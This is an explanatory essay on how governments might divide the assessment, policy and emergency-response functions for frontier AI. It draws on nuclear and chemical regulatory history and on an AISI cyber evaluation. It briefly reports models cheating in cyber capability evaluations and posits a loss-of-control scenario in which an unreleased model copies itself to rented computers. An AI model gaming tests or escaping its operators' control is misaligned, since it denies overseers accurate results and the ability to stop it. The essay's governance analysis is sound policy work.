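# How governments divide assessment, policy and emergency response for advanced AI

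## The three functions and what it means to separate them

Governments that deal with advanced AI have three jobs. The first is assessment, which means finding out what the systems can do, mostly by testing them. The second is policy preparation, which means preparing rules and legal powers before a risk becomes acute. The third is emergency response, which means having plans for events that leave only hours or days for a decision, such as an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network, or a loss of control, where a system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot readily stop it. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the main question is whether one institution should do all three jobs or each job should have its own.

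The question of how to divide these functions is older than AI, but AI makes it pressing again. Technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies, as noted in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that proposes three similar government capacities. A government that wants to judge a model for itself has to find scarce experts and decide which office gets them. Capabilities also change faster than most legislatures can pass laws. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, cites an earlier AISI estimate that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that frontier models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and reports that two newer models then beat that trend.

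### What each job involves

The best-known statement of the difference between measuring a danger and deciding what to do about it comes from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a National Research Council committee's study of cancer-causing chemicals, requested by the US Congress. It calls the first risk assessment and the second risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to describe the health effects of an exposure, including how uncertain that description is. Risk management compares the possible regulatory actions and picks one, taking into account engineering, economic, social and political considerations.

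AI assessment is risk assessment in this sense, in which a government body only measures what a system can do and how dangerous that is. Policy preparation covers much of what the committee called risk management but starts earlier, because officials draft rules and options for risks that may still be a year or two away.

The 1983 scheme has no place for emergencies. The committee was looking at chronic hazards, such as carcinogens in food, which rarely require an order within a day. For AI, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, define this missing function as work to predict, detect or prevent time-sensitive emergencies. Much of that work happens before an emergency begins. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the four phases in China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning,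 response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The paper suggests testing for dangerous capabilities in the first two phases, before anything has gone wrong. An emergency office and an assessment office may well want the same test for different purposes, so the purpose of a test distinguishes the two functions better than the test itself.

| | Assessment | Policy preparation | Emergency response |
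|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can this system do, and how certain is the finding? | Which rules and powers should exist, and at what cost? | Who does what in the next few hours? |
| Product | Test results and risk estimates | Draft rules, legal powers, thresholds | Plans, drills, alerts, orders |
| Timescale | Days to months per model, again for each new version | Months or years | Hours or days in an event; preparation all year |
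| Staff | Machine-learning engineers, cyber and biology specialists, statisticians | Lawyers, economists, policy officials | Duty officers, incident responders, liaison staff |
| Information needs | Access to the model, ideally before release | Test results, costs, benefits, the views of those affected | Live reports, contacts, a clear statement of legal authority |

The entry "preparation all year" is easy to underrate. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a deployed model or acting jointly with other states, against a library of scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not act in time without active preparation. They did the rating themselves, at most twice per item, and treat the numbers as tentative. The need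 for preparation is still hard to dispute, because steps such as creating a legal power take time.

The same paper gives a reason why emergency planners ask a different kind of question from risk analysts. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting preparations did not account for the symptomless transmission of COVID-19. Planners who ask what the state must be able to do across many possible events depend less on predicting the right one.

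### Four degrees of separation

People who favour "separating" these functions can mean quite different things. The weakest version is a conceptual distinction within one team. The team both tests a model and recommends what to do, but it records its findings separately from its recommendation, so that a reader can accept the findings and dispute the recommendation.

In 1983, US regulators mostly kept assessment and policy in one unit, which the National Research Council called integration. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace-safety regulator, the people who assessed a substance worked with the people who drafted the rule. Staff who work together can still distinguish assessment from policy, but the arrangement does not ensure that they do. OSHA prepared no separate assessment document before it proposed a rule, so the public first saw the findings in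 the preamble to the proposal, alongside the conclusions the agency meant to draw from them.

An agency can go one step further and give assessment its own unit, with its own staff and manager, while a single agency head stays in charge of both that unit and the regulatory staff. The Carcinogen Assessment Group at the Environmental Protection Agency was one such unit. A separate office on an organisation chart can be misleading, because it may have been set up for other reasons. The Bureau of Foods at the Food and Drug Administration also had a separate office for risk assessment, but the committee counted the bureau as integrated because the office was meant to group scientists by discipline, not to separate them from the regulatory staff.

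Institutional separation in the strict sense starts with separate agencies that have different heads, budgets or legal mandates. For example, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health supplied scientific documents on workplace hazards, while OSHA, a separate agency, made the rules. But OSHA's staff also did their own literature reviews and wrote the final risk assessment, so much of the assessment stayed with the regulator.

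Separation is strongest when a statute protects a body's independence. The law might fix the director's term, limit the grounds for dismissal or require the body to publish its findings. A minister who dislikes a result then needs the legislature to change the arrangement, whereas the executive can withdraw the mandate of an agency without such protection. A statute that creates an agency does not necessarily protect its independence, because it can still let the president dismiss the agency's head at will.

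Outside review panels are hard to place on the scale because an agency at any point on it can add one. The National Research Council treated them as a separate model. It noted that panels asked only to review sometimes wrote long critiques with substitute findings, which made it difficult to tell who had made the assessment.

The committee's advice depended on the degree of separation. It urged regulators to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and choosing a response, but it rejected moving assessment to a separate organisation. A government can also separate some functions more than others. For example, it might give assessment its own agency and leave policy and emergency planning together in one ministry.

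### One test result in three offices

One finding illustrates the division of labour. In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports how the model, from the American developer Anthropic, performed in a simulated attack on a corporate network. The simulation has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

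An assessor who sees three successes in ten attempts can give a best estimate of 30%, but should add that ten attempts are too few for a precise figure. The exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent and each has the same unknown chance of success. If that chance were 6.7%, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, as would three or fewer if it were 65.2%. Values outside those limits fit the result badly, but any value between them is still plausible.

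The interval accounts only for chance variation across the ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but said it could not be sure how the model would perform against well-defended ones. The test may also understate what the model can do. Performance was still rising at AISI's computation limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so an attacker using more computation might do better. Assessors also have to check how a model reached its result before counting it as a success, because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

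The policy team has to decide whether 30% is too much, since none of this settles it. The team also has to consider whether the developer should have to restrict who may use the model, and whether the government should help small organisations to improve their defences or require them to. AISI regards these capabilities as useful to both attackers and defenders, so the team must ask whether a delay would deprive defenders of a tool they need. These decisions require information that no test of the model can supply, such as how many real networks resemble the simulated one and what it would cost to fix them.

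Sooner or later the team will want a threshold, and value judgements are hardest to avoid there. Suppose a draft rule demands extra safeguards for any model that completes the simulation more than half the time. If officials go by the best estimate, Mythos Preview escapes the rule, since 30% is less than half. If the developer has to show that the whole 95% interval lies below half, the rule applies, since the interval reaches 65%. The data and the figure of one half are the same in both versions. They differ in who bears the cost of a mistake, the developer or the possible victims, and statistics cannot decide that. (More attempts would help, but only by shrinking the zone in which it matters.)

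The 30% is the success rate for a single attempt, so officials also have to decide whether the rule is for attackers who can keep trying or for those who may be stopped after one failure. If the 30% is right, an attacker who could try ten times, with the same odds each time, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Even at the bottom of the interval, the probability is about 50%. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the attack.

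"More than half of attempts" is a capability threshold because it concerns what the model can do, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a proxy for risk. A risk threshold states the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent continued safe flight no more than once in a billion flight hours, and the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung collect these figures in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They prefer risk thresholds in principle but consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on, so they recommend that companies use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

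Someone still has to set the acceptable level of risk by deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to make these decisions. The 1983 committee made the underlying point about chemicals when it wrote, in its chapter on definitions, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, that choosing a regulatory response "necessarily requires the use of value judgments".

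Assessors also make judgements. AISI chose an undefended network, ten attempts and a cap on tokens, and other defensible choices would have given a different number. The National Research Council called such choices risk assessment policy, and it traced some of the controversy over chemical rules to a failure to distinguish them from political choices about which risks to accept. Even the strongest degree of separation will therefore not fully separate facts from values. Assessors can at least state their choices openly, so that the policy team knows what the results depend on.

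The emergency planner needs far less precision, because a 7% chance and a 65% chance both call for a plan. Mengesha and colleagues list what the planner needs to know for a related scenario, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers: who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom to consult, and what legal powers officials would need to stop it. For an attack on a hospital with a model like Mythos Preview, the planner needs to know whether the hospital knows whom to call at night, whether the National Cyber Security Centre (to which AISI's post refers organisations for advice) or some other body takes charge, and whether anyone can order a developer to cut off the attacker's account.

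The planner also wants to know when the capability will spread beyond the developer's control. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, give one indication. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed on cyber tasks much like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap held, open-weight models would roughly match Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between August and November 2026. This range is more useful for planning than as a forecast, because AISI cautioned that its finding did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps.

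All three offices have to work with results that go out of date quickly. By May 2026 AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. AISI reported that this version finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved. The exact interval for 6 successes in 10 attempts is 26% to 88%, which overlaps the earlier interval, so on the first simulation alone an assessor could not be sure that the newer version was better. But under the draft rule, officials who went by the best estimate would now have to demand safeguards. They would have missed the change if they tested only when a developer launched a new model.

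Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on triggers, which are findings or events that oblige a government body to act or to alert another. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action altogether, and using a single trigger for all purposes invites such disputes. The functions can have different triggers. An alert to the emergency planner causes little disruption, so a single complete run could reasonably set it off. An order to keep a model off the market is far more disruptive, and a policy team may want much better evidence than ten attempts provide.

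## The arguments for separate bodies and the arguments against

Few authors propose one office each for assessment, policy preparation and emergencies. Most who favour separate bodies divide the work differently, so their arguments apply only partly to this three-way division.

Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*, applied a structure from finance to the UK's handling of extreme risks, including AI. Small units inside government departments would manage each risk from day to day. A Chief Risk Officer would assign risks to ministers and hold them to account, and an institute of 13 people outside government would audit the arrangement and advise the officer. One reason given is that the UK had no set process or oversight body to ensure that departments' risk plans were adequate. Its plan for pandemic influenza, for instance, did not provide for a lockdown. The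 scheme would separate managing risks from checking how well they are managed, but it would not give assessment its own body, because the AI unit would both track progress in the technology and manage the risk.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose a different division in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a response to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. They want to keep three things separate from one another: the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", the shared testing infrastructure, and the evaluations. AI companies could pay for the infrastructure but never for the specifications. They worry about repeating the example of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

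Other proposals come closer to separating assessment from policy. *AI Action Plan* (2024), a set of recommendations to the US executive branch, would create an observatory to keep the government's view of AI up to date and an interagency task force to oversee safeguards. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) would have AI safety institutes audit the riskiest systems, while regulators guarantee access and connect the results to enforcement. On emergency response, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recounts that in September 2024 a group of AI experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, called on governments to establish institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

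### Findings that suit the policy

Officials who have committed to a policy have a motive to prefer findings that support it. If they also manage the assessors, they can act on that motive without asking anyone to lie, for example by choosing which tests to run or ordering another round of checks on an unwelcome result. Findings are therefore more trustworthy when the assessors work for someone else.

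*Beyond Training* (2026) finds support for this in aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. It argues that without that separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them. An important difference is that an AI evaluator has to decide what to look for, whereas a crash investigator starts from an event that everyone agrees took place.

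The main objection to separating assessment from policy is that choosing which risks to measure involves value judgements. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) found that existing evaluation methods favour some kinds of risk over others and are particularly poor at detecting effects on minority communities. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. If a government moves its assessors out of the policy department, someone still has to make that choice, and that person may be further from elected control.

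The objection only slightly weakens the claim that people with a stake in a result should not control it. Ministers could publicly choose which risks to study and leave the methods and the wording of the results to the assessors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for secret intelligence, in which a small group with security clearances could use the intelligence to improve the tests without the government writing them.

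Whoever sets a separate evaluator's mandate can still change it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the mandate of AISI, which is not a regulator, shifted twice in 15 months. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) recommends that Congress permanently establish the US testing institute in statute and staff it with nonpartisan technical experts. Either step would probably protect findings better than a separate office that a minister can redirect.

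### Urgent work and the testing schedule

Emergencies rightly take priority over scheduled work. If the same people respond to emergencies and test AI systems, each emergency takes time away from testing, some of which cannot wait. A government that wants steady assessment therefore needs testing staff whom it does not reassign during emergencies.

Suppose a government has 30 evaluators who each work 46 weeks a year, for a total of 1,380 person-weeks. If four emergencies a year each occupy 10 evaluators for six weeks, they take up 4 × 10 × 6 = 240 person-weeks, or about 17% of the total.

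The average understates the disruption, because a third of the team is missing for 24 weeks of the year if the emergencies do not overlap. Under a rule like the one Hassabis proposed, a developer would submit a model at most 30 days before release, and a six-week emergency would last longer than that. If the missing people were the only ones who could run a particular test, the government would not get the result before release.

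The table compares four ways to staff the work, still with four emergencies a year.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Person-weeks left for evaluation | Person-weeks the emergency team has left for preparation |
|---|---|---|
| One shared team of 30 | 1,140 | No separate team |
| 20 evaluators, with the other 10 moved to an emergency team | 920 | 220 |
| 30 evaluators and 10 newly hired technical experts for emergencies | 1,380 | 220 |
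| 30 evaluators and 6 newly hired coordinators, who do six-tenths of the emergency work | 1,284 | 132 |

Moving ten evaluators into an emergency team leaves less time for evaluation than sharing them does. The separate team gets 220 person-weeks for plans and drills, but a shared team could set aside the same 220 and still have 920 left for evaluation. The move adds no working time, but it protects the testing schedule from interruption and makes it harder for managers to put off the drills. It also makes the government less flexible. Two simultaneous emergencies would need 20 people, and the team has 10. With eight or more emergencies a year, the team could not keep up even if they were evenly spaced.

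The strongest objection to the staffing argument is that experts are scarce, so there may be no new staff to hire. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes the capable teams in the US government as often small and overextended. If the emergency team hires from the same few candidates as the evaluators, every expert it recruits is one the evaluators cannot hire, and the result is the second row of the table rather than the third. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, would avoid narrow functional roles while talent is limited and put the best people in small teams with a wide remit.

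A separate team therefore helps most when much of the emergency work does not need evaluators. Duty officers, lawyers and liaison staff come from a larger labour market, and in the last row, using them cuts the loss to evaluation from 240 person-weeks to 96. With only one emergency a year, however, the shared team would lose 60 person-weeks, about 4%, which would hardly justify a standing team of technical experts.

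### Different skills and clearances

The three functions need different kinds of staff, some of whom need access to classified intelligence while others need to publish. One organisation will struggle to recruit, manage and security-clear all of them on the same terms, so each group should have its own organisation.

The argument about skills is weak, since ordinary ministries employ lawyers, economists and engineers under one head. The argument about clearances is stronger. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some findings about frontier models will be national-security secrets, and that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be a prime target for espionage. They also warn that secrecy designations expand when nobody defines their limits. They would set three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and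 classified details of capabilities. These concerns are a good reason to separate secret work from open work, but a weaker reason to separate assessment, policy and emergency response, since each includes both kinds of work.

Information can get lost when one body hands work to another. An emergency planner who heard only that Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack would not know that the network was undefended or that most attempts failed. Policy officials can also miss information when another body does the testing. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) argues that a governance institution able to run its own tests could tailor its proposals better to the state of the technology.

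The objection is strongest for emergencies, where there may be no time to ask for the missing detail. According to *Taking control* (2023), an emergency system must at least be able to identify an imminent emergency and respond swiftly. A government with both abilities in different agencies can still fail if the warning arrives late. Mengesha and colleagues tentatively judged as many as 12 of 13 government capabilities to be indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, so a gap in any of these would defeat the response.

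*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes combining functions. It recommends giving AI safety institutes formal crisis-response mandates in addition to their advisory and monitoring roles. Its case studies of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19 suggest that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. This is a strong argument for preparing early but a weaker one for a single body, because a separate emergency office would also meet that condition if the government had set it up before the crisis.

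### What companies will disclose

Some information a government needs, such as news of a near miss inside a developer's own systems, may be available only from the developer. A company that expects to be punished for disclosing something has a reason to disclose less. The argument is therefore that the body that collects the information should have no power to punish.

US aviation works partly on this principle. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes reporting systems that grant limited immunity from enforcement, so that people can report safety problems without fear of punishment. But *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) explains that a developer that reports its own incidents also risks its reputation, especially if it cannot trust competitors to do the same. It suggests anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party. A body without powers would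 not be enough, because a published incident harms a company's reputation whoever publishes it.

For serious accidents, an investigator's power to demand evidence may matter more than whether it can also punish. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, has no regulatory powers, and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules that follow. But *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that the board's investigators have full access to flight and maintenance records and can interview staff, so they do not have to rely on an airline's goodwill. In nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigates major incidents and changes the safety rules, as it did in 1980 after a research programme that followed the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

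Developers can easily ignore a body with neither power. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute noted reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. It compared the arrangement to testing drugs by standards set by the manufacturer, with no regulator able to refuse approval, and concluded that evaluation is meaningless without the power to block a dangerous model. Governments can ignore a small body as well. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* cites a press report in which industry sources called the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre "sidelined".

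A test can matter if someone else acts on it, so "meaningless" goes too far. AISI cannot impose decisions on governments or companies, yet CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Washington and Brussels respect it. Brookings cites the US standards agency NIST, which has ranked facial-recognition algorithms since 2017. Developers submit them voluntarily, and buyers use the rankings to compare products. But a good ranking helps sell a product, and a frontier developer may have much less to gain from a test showing that its model can attack networks.

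One compromise is to let one body test and another enforce, as *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* recommends, but companies would still have the same reason to withhold information if every finding went to the enforcer. A government would need to protect voluntary reports but not compulsory test results. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes how to support voluntary reporting alongside a mandatory system among its research questions.

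### Setting a threshold and judging it

A body that both sets a threshold and decides whether a model crosses it can avoid an awkward result by reading its own rule generously. Outsiders may be unable to tell, particularly if the threshold is secret. When a different body makes the judgement, both organisations have to go along with a generous reading, so errors and favours are harder to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this argument about a US executive order that gives one official both roles. The paper proposes using outside assessors from government-funded research centres, and accepts that they would add time and cost.

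A body independent of ministers or departments may still both set standards and conduct audits. A House of Lords committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the departments, headed by a Chief Risk Officer. According to the UK Government's response, the office would have set resilience standards and conducted the audits.

A precise enough rule can achieve some of what separate bodies would. Mythos Preview falls outside the earlier draft rule on AISI's simulated attack if the best estimate is used, but within it if the upper end of the interval is used. A body with both roles could wait for the result before choosing which figure to use. Requiring it to publish that choice before the test would remove most of this freedom without creating a new organisation. A second body would still be useful for catching mistakes in the test itself.

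The argument against separate bodies is that no single body is responsible for the whole problem. If a dangerous model reaches the public, the body that set the threshold and the body that ran the tests can blame each other. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in organisations that use AI, which often respond to regulation by spreading oversight across compliance, legal, risk, security and other departments. It proposes that regulatory pressure is associated with more formal governance structures but less concentrated authority over the AI systems. This is a hypothesis about organisations in general, so it only suggests what might happen in governments.

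Some supporters of separation accept the point. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre, recommends that a different government body manage each of the three lines of defence, but also calls for a single point of accountability for risk management across government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that separating ownership, oversight and assurance makes accountability clearer. Both can be right, because separation can clarify who is responsible for each part of the work while a government still has to name someone responsible for the overall result.

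### Arrangements between one body and three

Several of the benefits of separation do not require fully separate bodies. A government can appoint separate heads for assessment and emergency planning, with separate budgets, and still let both teams read the same test records. The emergency planner would then see AISI's caveats as well as its main findings. Sharing records exposes sensitive details to more people, so the government would have to use the levels of disclosure that Nguyen and colleagues propose to decide who can see what.

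To stop a superior from ignoring such a head, Ord suggests adding a second reporting line. Chief risk officers in companies draw much of their authority from reporting both to the chief executive and to the chair of a risk committee, who is usually independent. Ord would have the government's officer report to the Cabinet Secretary, the UK's most senior civil servant, and to an oversight committee chaired by the head of the outside institute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed two similar reporting lines for the UK's Head of Resilience, and modelled the independent institute on the Climate Change Committee, a statutory body outside government. If one superior ignores a warning, the officer can take it to the other. But the two could give conflicting instructions, which would be most harmful in an emergency, so one of them should have clear command once an emergency begins.

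A duty to publish also makes a small body harder to ignore. A statute could require the assessor to publish its findings and methods, and the responsible minister to reply by a fixed date. The minister could still reject the advice, but would have to do so in public. Publication works badly for findings that would help an attacker, but those could go to a parliamentary committee in a confidential report instead.

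Seconded staff address the shortage of experts more directly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends a reserve corps of outside specialists who already have security clearances, along with contracts that a government can activate at once, because federal hiring typically takes months and a crisis may leave only days. In the invented example, if ten reservists served in each emergency, the evaluators would keep all 1,380 of their person-weeks. But many of the best candidates work in the AI industry, and anyone employed by the company whose model caused the emergency has a conflict of interest and may also be busy with the same emergency at work. A government would therefore need more than ten people on its list to have ten available.

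Agreed triggers make handoffs between bodies less likely to fail, provided they specify who must do what. For instance, a rule could require the assessor to send the full results to the emergency office within a day of a single complete run of AISI's simulated attack, and require the office to answer within two. This would prevent the assessor from withholding the finding and the office from claiming it was never told. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose defining in advance the conditions that give a government special decision-making powers in a crisis, and making those powers democratically accountable.

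Joint exercises test whether these arrangements work. CNAS recommends regular tabletop exercises with government, companies and nonprofits, and a review after each real incident. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), one speaker argued that responders need relationships formed over years of planning, training and exercising, because it is too late to start forming them during a crisis. Exercises also use some of the evaluators' time. With the figures used above, two one-week exercises a year with ten evaluators each would take 20 person-weeks, about 1.4% of the total.

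## Earlier splits and mergers in nuclear, chemical, food and disaster agencies

Governments rearranged similar functions long before frontier models existed, and four cases are well documented. The United States divided its atomic energy agency in 1974. A 1983 study of how American regulators assessed chemicals advised against moving that work elsewhere. The European Union created a separate food safety assessor in 2002. Between 2005 and 2007, the United States removed disaster preparedness from its emergency agency and then returned it.

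The three reorganisations followed crises or long disputes, and legislators changed other things at the same time, so nobody can attribute later results to the new structure alone. The cases are most useful for their details, because each government divided the functions differently.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress set up the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies and left the AEC with three duties: making weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) calls these duties in many respects inseparable and incompatible.

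The conflict showed within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design than the common water-cooled type, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported internally that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, with the application still under review, the AEC's chairman told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional construction permit. One of the three who voted in favor admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said waiting might delay "a very important program".

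The panel reached an unwelcome conclusion and put it in writing, so the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power did not corrupt the assessment in this case. But the commissioners overrode the panel and tried to keep its report secret. They refused to give it to Michigan's governor, and offered it to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, only if the committee kept it confidential.

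The Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead gave the expert panel a basis in statute, ordered the publication of its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor.

These measures addressed the 1956 failure but did not prevent another. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at an Idaho test site tried emergency cooling on a simulated reactor core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it escaped through the same break that had caused the loss of coolant. According to the official history by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the experiment was in many ways a poor model of a real reactor, but it cast doubt on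 the methods used to predict such accidents. The NRC's *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975* recounts that the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. The 1957 publication rule did not apply, because it covered the panel's reports on licences and not the AEC's own research.

The AEC had reasons to keep quiet about the tests. Utilities wanted faster licensing, and the chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder programme. The AEC had already diverted money to that programme from safety research on existing reactors, despite complaints from its regulatory staff and its expert panel. When news of the tests came out, the AEC held 135 days of hearings, which exposed disagreements among its own experts.

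A new chairman, James Schlesinger, tried to fix the problem without a reorganisation. In October 1971 he told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its battles and described the agency as a referee. According to the NRC's history, the results were mixed at best. The history also credits the AEC's regulatory staff, as the agency's critics did not, with having imposed many requirements against the industry's wishes.

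Safety was only one reason for the split that followed. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that would concentrate on licensing reactors and, presumably, do it faster. The NRC notes that both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted promotion and regulation in different agencies. The two groups hoped for quite different results from the separation.

The U.S. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* moved licensing and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most of the remaining work to an Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC has five members who serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president can remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The act also addressed the old worry about expertise by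 giving the NRC its own research office and requiring other federal agencies to provide it with research services and access to their facilities.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 kept assessment, policy and emergency planning together in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC tests and reviews reactor systems and writes the rules for them, and the act requires one of its offices to develop contingency plans for theft and sabotage. Congress took away only the duty to promote the industry. For AI, this supports keeping model testers out of a ministry whose job is to help AI companies grow, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the testers should also write the rules.

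The independent regulator faced its most serious accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when a valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the reactor core melted. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. The emergency response was also confused. The NRC's chairman feared a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, and thousands of people left before the NRC established that there was too little oxygen for an explosion. Afterwards the NRC strengthened emergency planning and set up an office to review operating data from all plants.

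Separation from the promoters therefore did not guarantee that the regulator would notice a warning or handle a crisis well. The NRC (2014) later claimed that the split had led the way in "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but the agency was judging its own founding. It is easier to accept the more modest claim in the NRC's history that once the regulators had the final word, other priorities were less likely to override their judgement on safety. It is impossible to say whether an undivided AEC would have handled the 1970s worse. Many of the same people did the same work before and after the split.

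### What the 1983 chemicals report recommended

In its 1983 study, the National Research Council committee asked only for a conceptual distinction between assessment and policy, and opposed moving assessment out of the regulatory agencies altogether. People still sometimes cite the study in support of separate organisations.

Critics suspected that the agencies' policy aims were shaping the science. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, raised the idea of moving assessment to an organisation outside the regulatory agencies, as did a bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 638. The committee thought that much of the criticism came from people who disliked the resulting rules. It thought the real problem was how little evidence there was about health hazards, which no reorganisation would fix.

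*Recommendations*, the closing chapter of the National Academies' report, did not recommend any particular organisational arrangement within agencies. Each agency could decide whether to give its assessors a separate unit, depending on the costs and benefits in its own programmes.

The committee rejected a completely separate organisation for practical reasons. Assessors need to know which policy options are being considered, because they calculate how much exposure each would leave, and new options may appear during the work. Decision-makers need to hear directly from the assessors how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on assumptions. A separate body might also deliver its assessments too late or in a form the regulator could not use. Finally, reorganising would cause disruption, and its benefits were uncertain.

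The committee had also surveyed the agencies' structures for evidence that separation worked. It found no clear sign that the influence of policy on assessment varied with the degree of administrative separation. The survey therefore does not support creating separate bodies, but it also does not show that they make no difference, because there were few agencies to compare, they differed in many other ways, and outsiders cannot easily see undue influence inside an agency.

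The committee recommended procedures rather than a new organisation. An agency should write a full risk assessment before it decides whether to regulate, and publish it in time for people to use it. A panel of independent scientists should then review the assessment before any major action or decision not to act, because agencies listen less to criticism once they have announced a plan. No panel member could be an employee of the agency or have a substantial stake in the substance being assessed. The agency's head would still appoint the panel, from nominations that the public could add to. The agency would not be bound by the panel's critique, but should discuss any important criticism when it proposed a rule.

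As an exception, when a hazard called for immediate action, the agency could act first under its existing legal powers and submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards. A government could fairly easily copy this for AI by requiring an official who restricts a model overnight to submit a written justification soon afterwards for outside review.

The confusion about what the report recommended is understandable, because some officials separated assessment from policy more sharply than the committee did. *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991), in the magazine *Regulation*, quotes William Ruckelshaus, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), insisting in 1983 that assessment rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only". The committee had concluded that no assessment could be completely free of policy considerations. The distinction was not new, as the EPA's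 history of its own practice shows that earlier guidance on pesticides and cancer had recommended analysing the health data independently of the economic impact.

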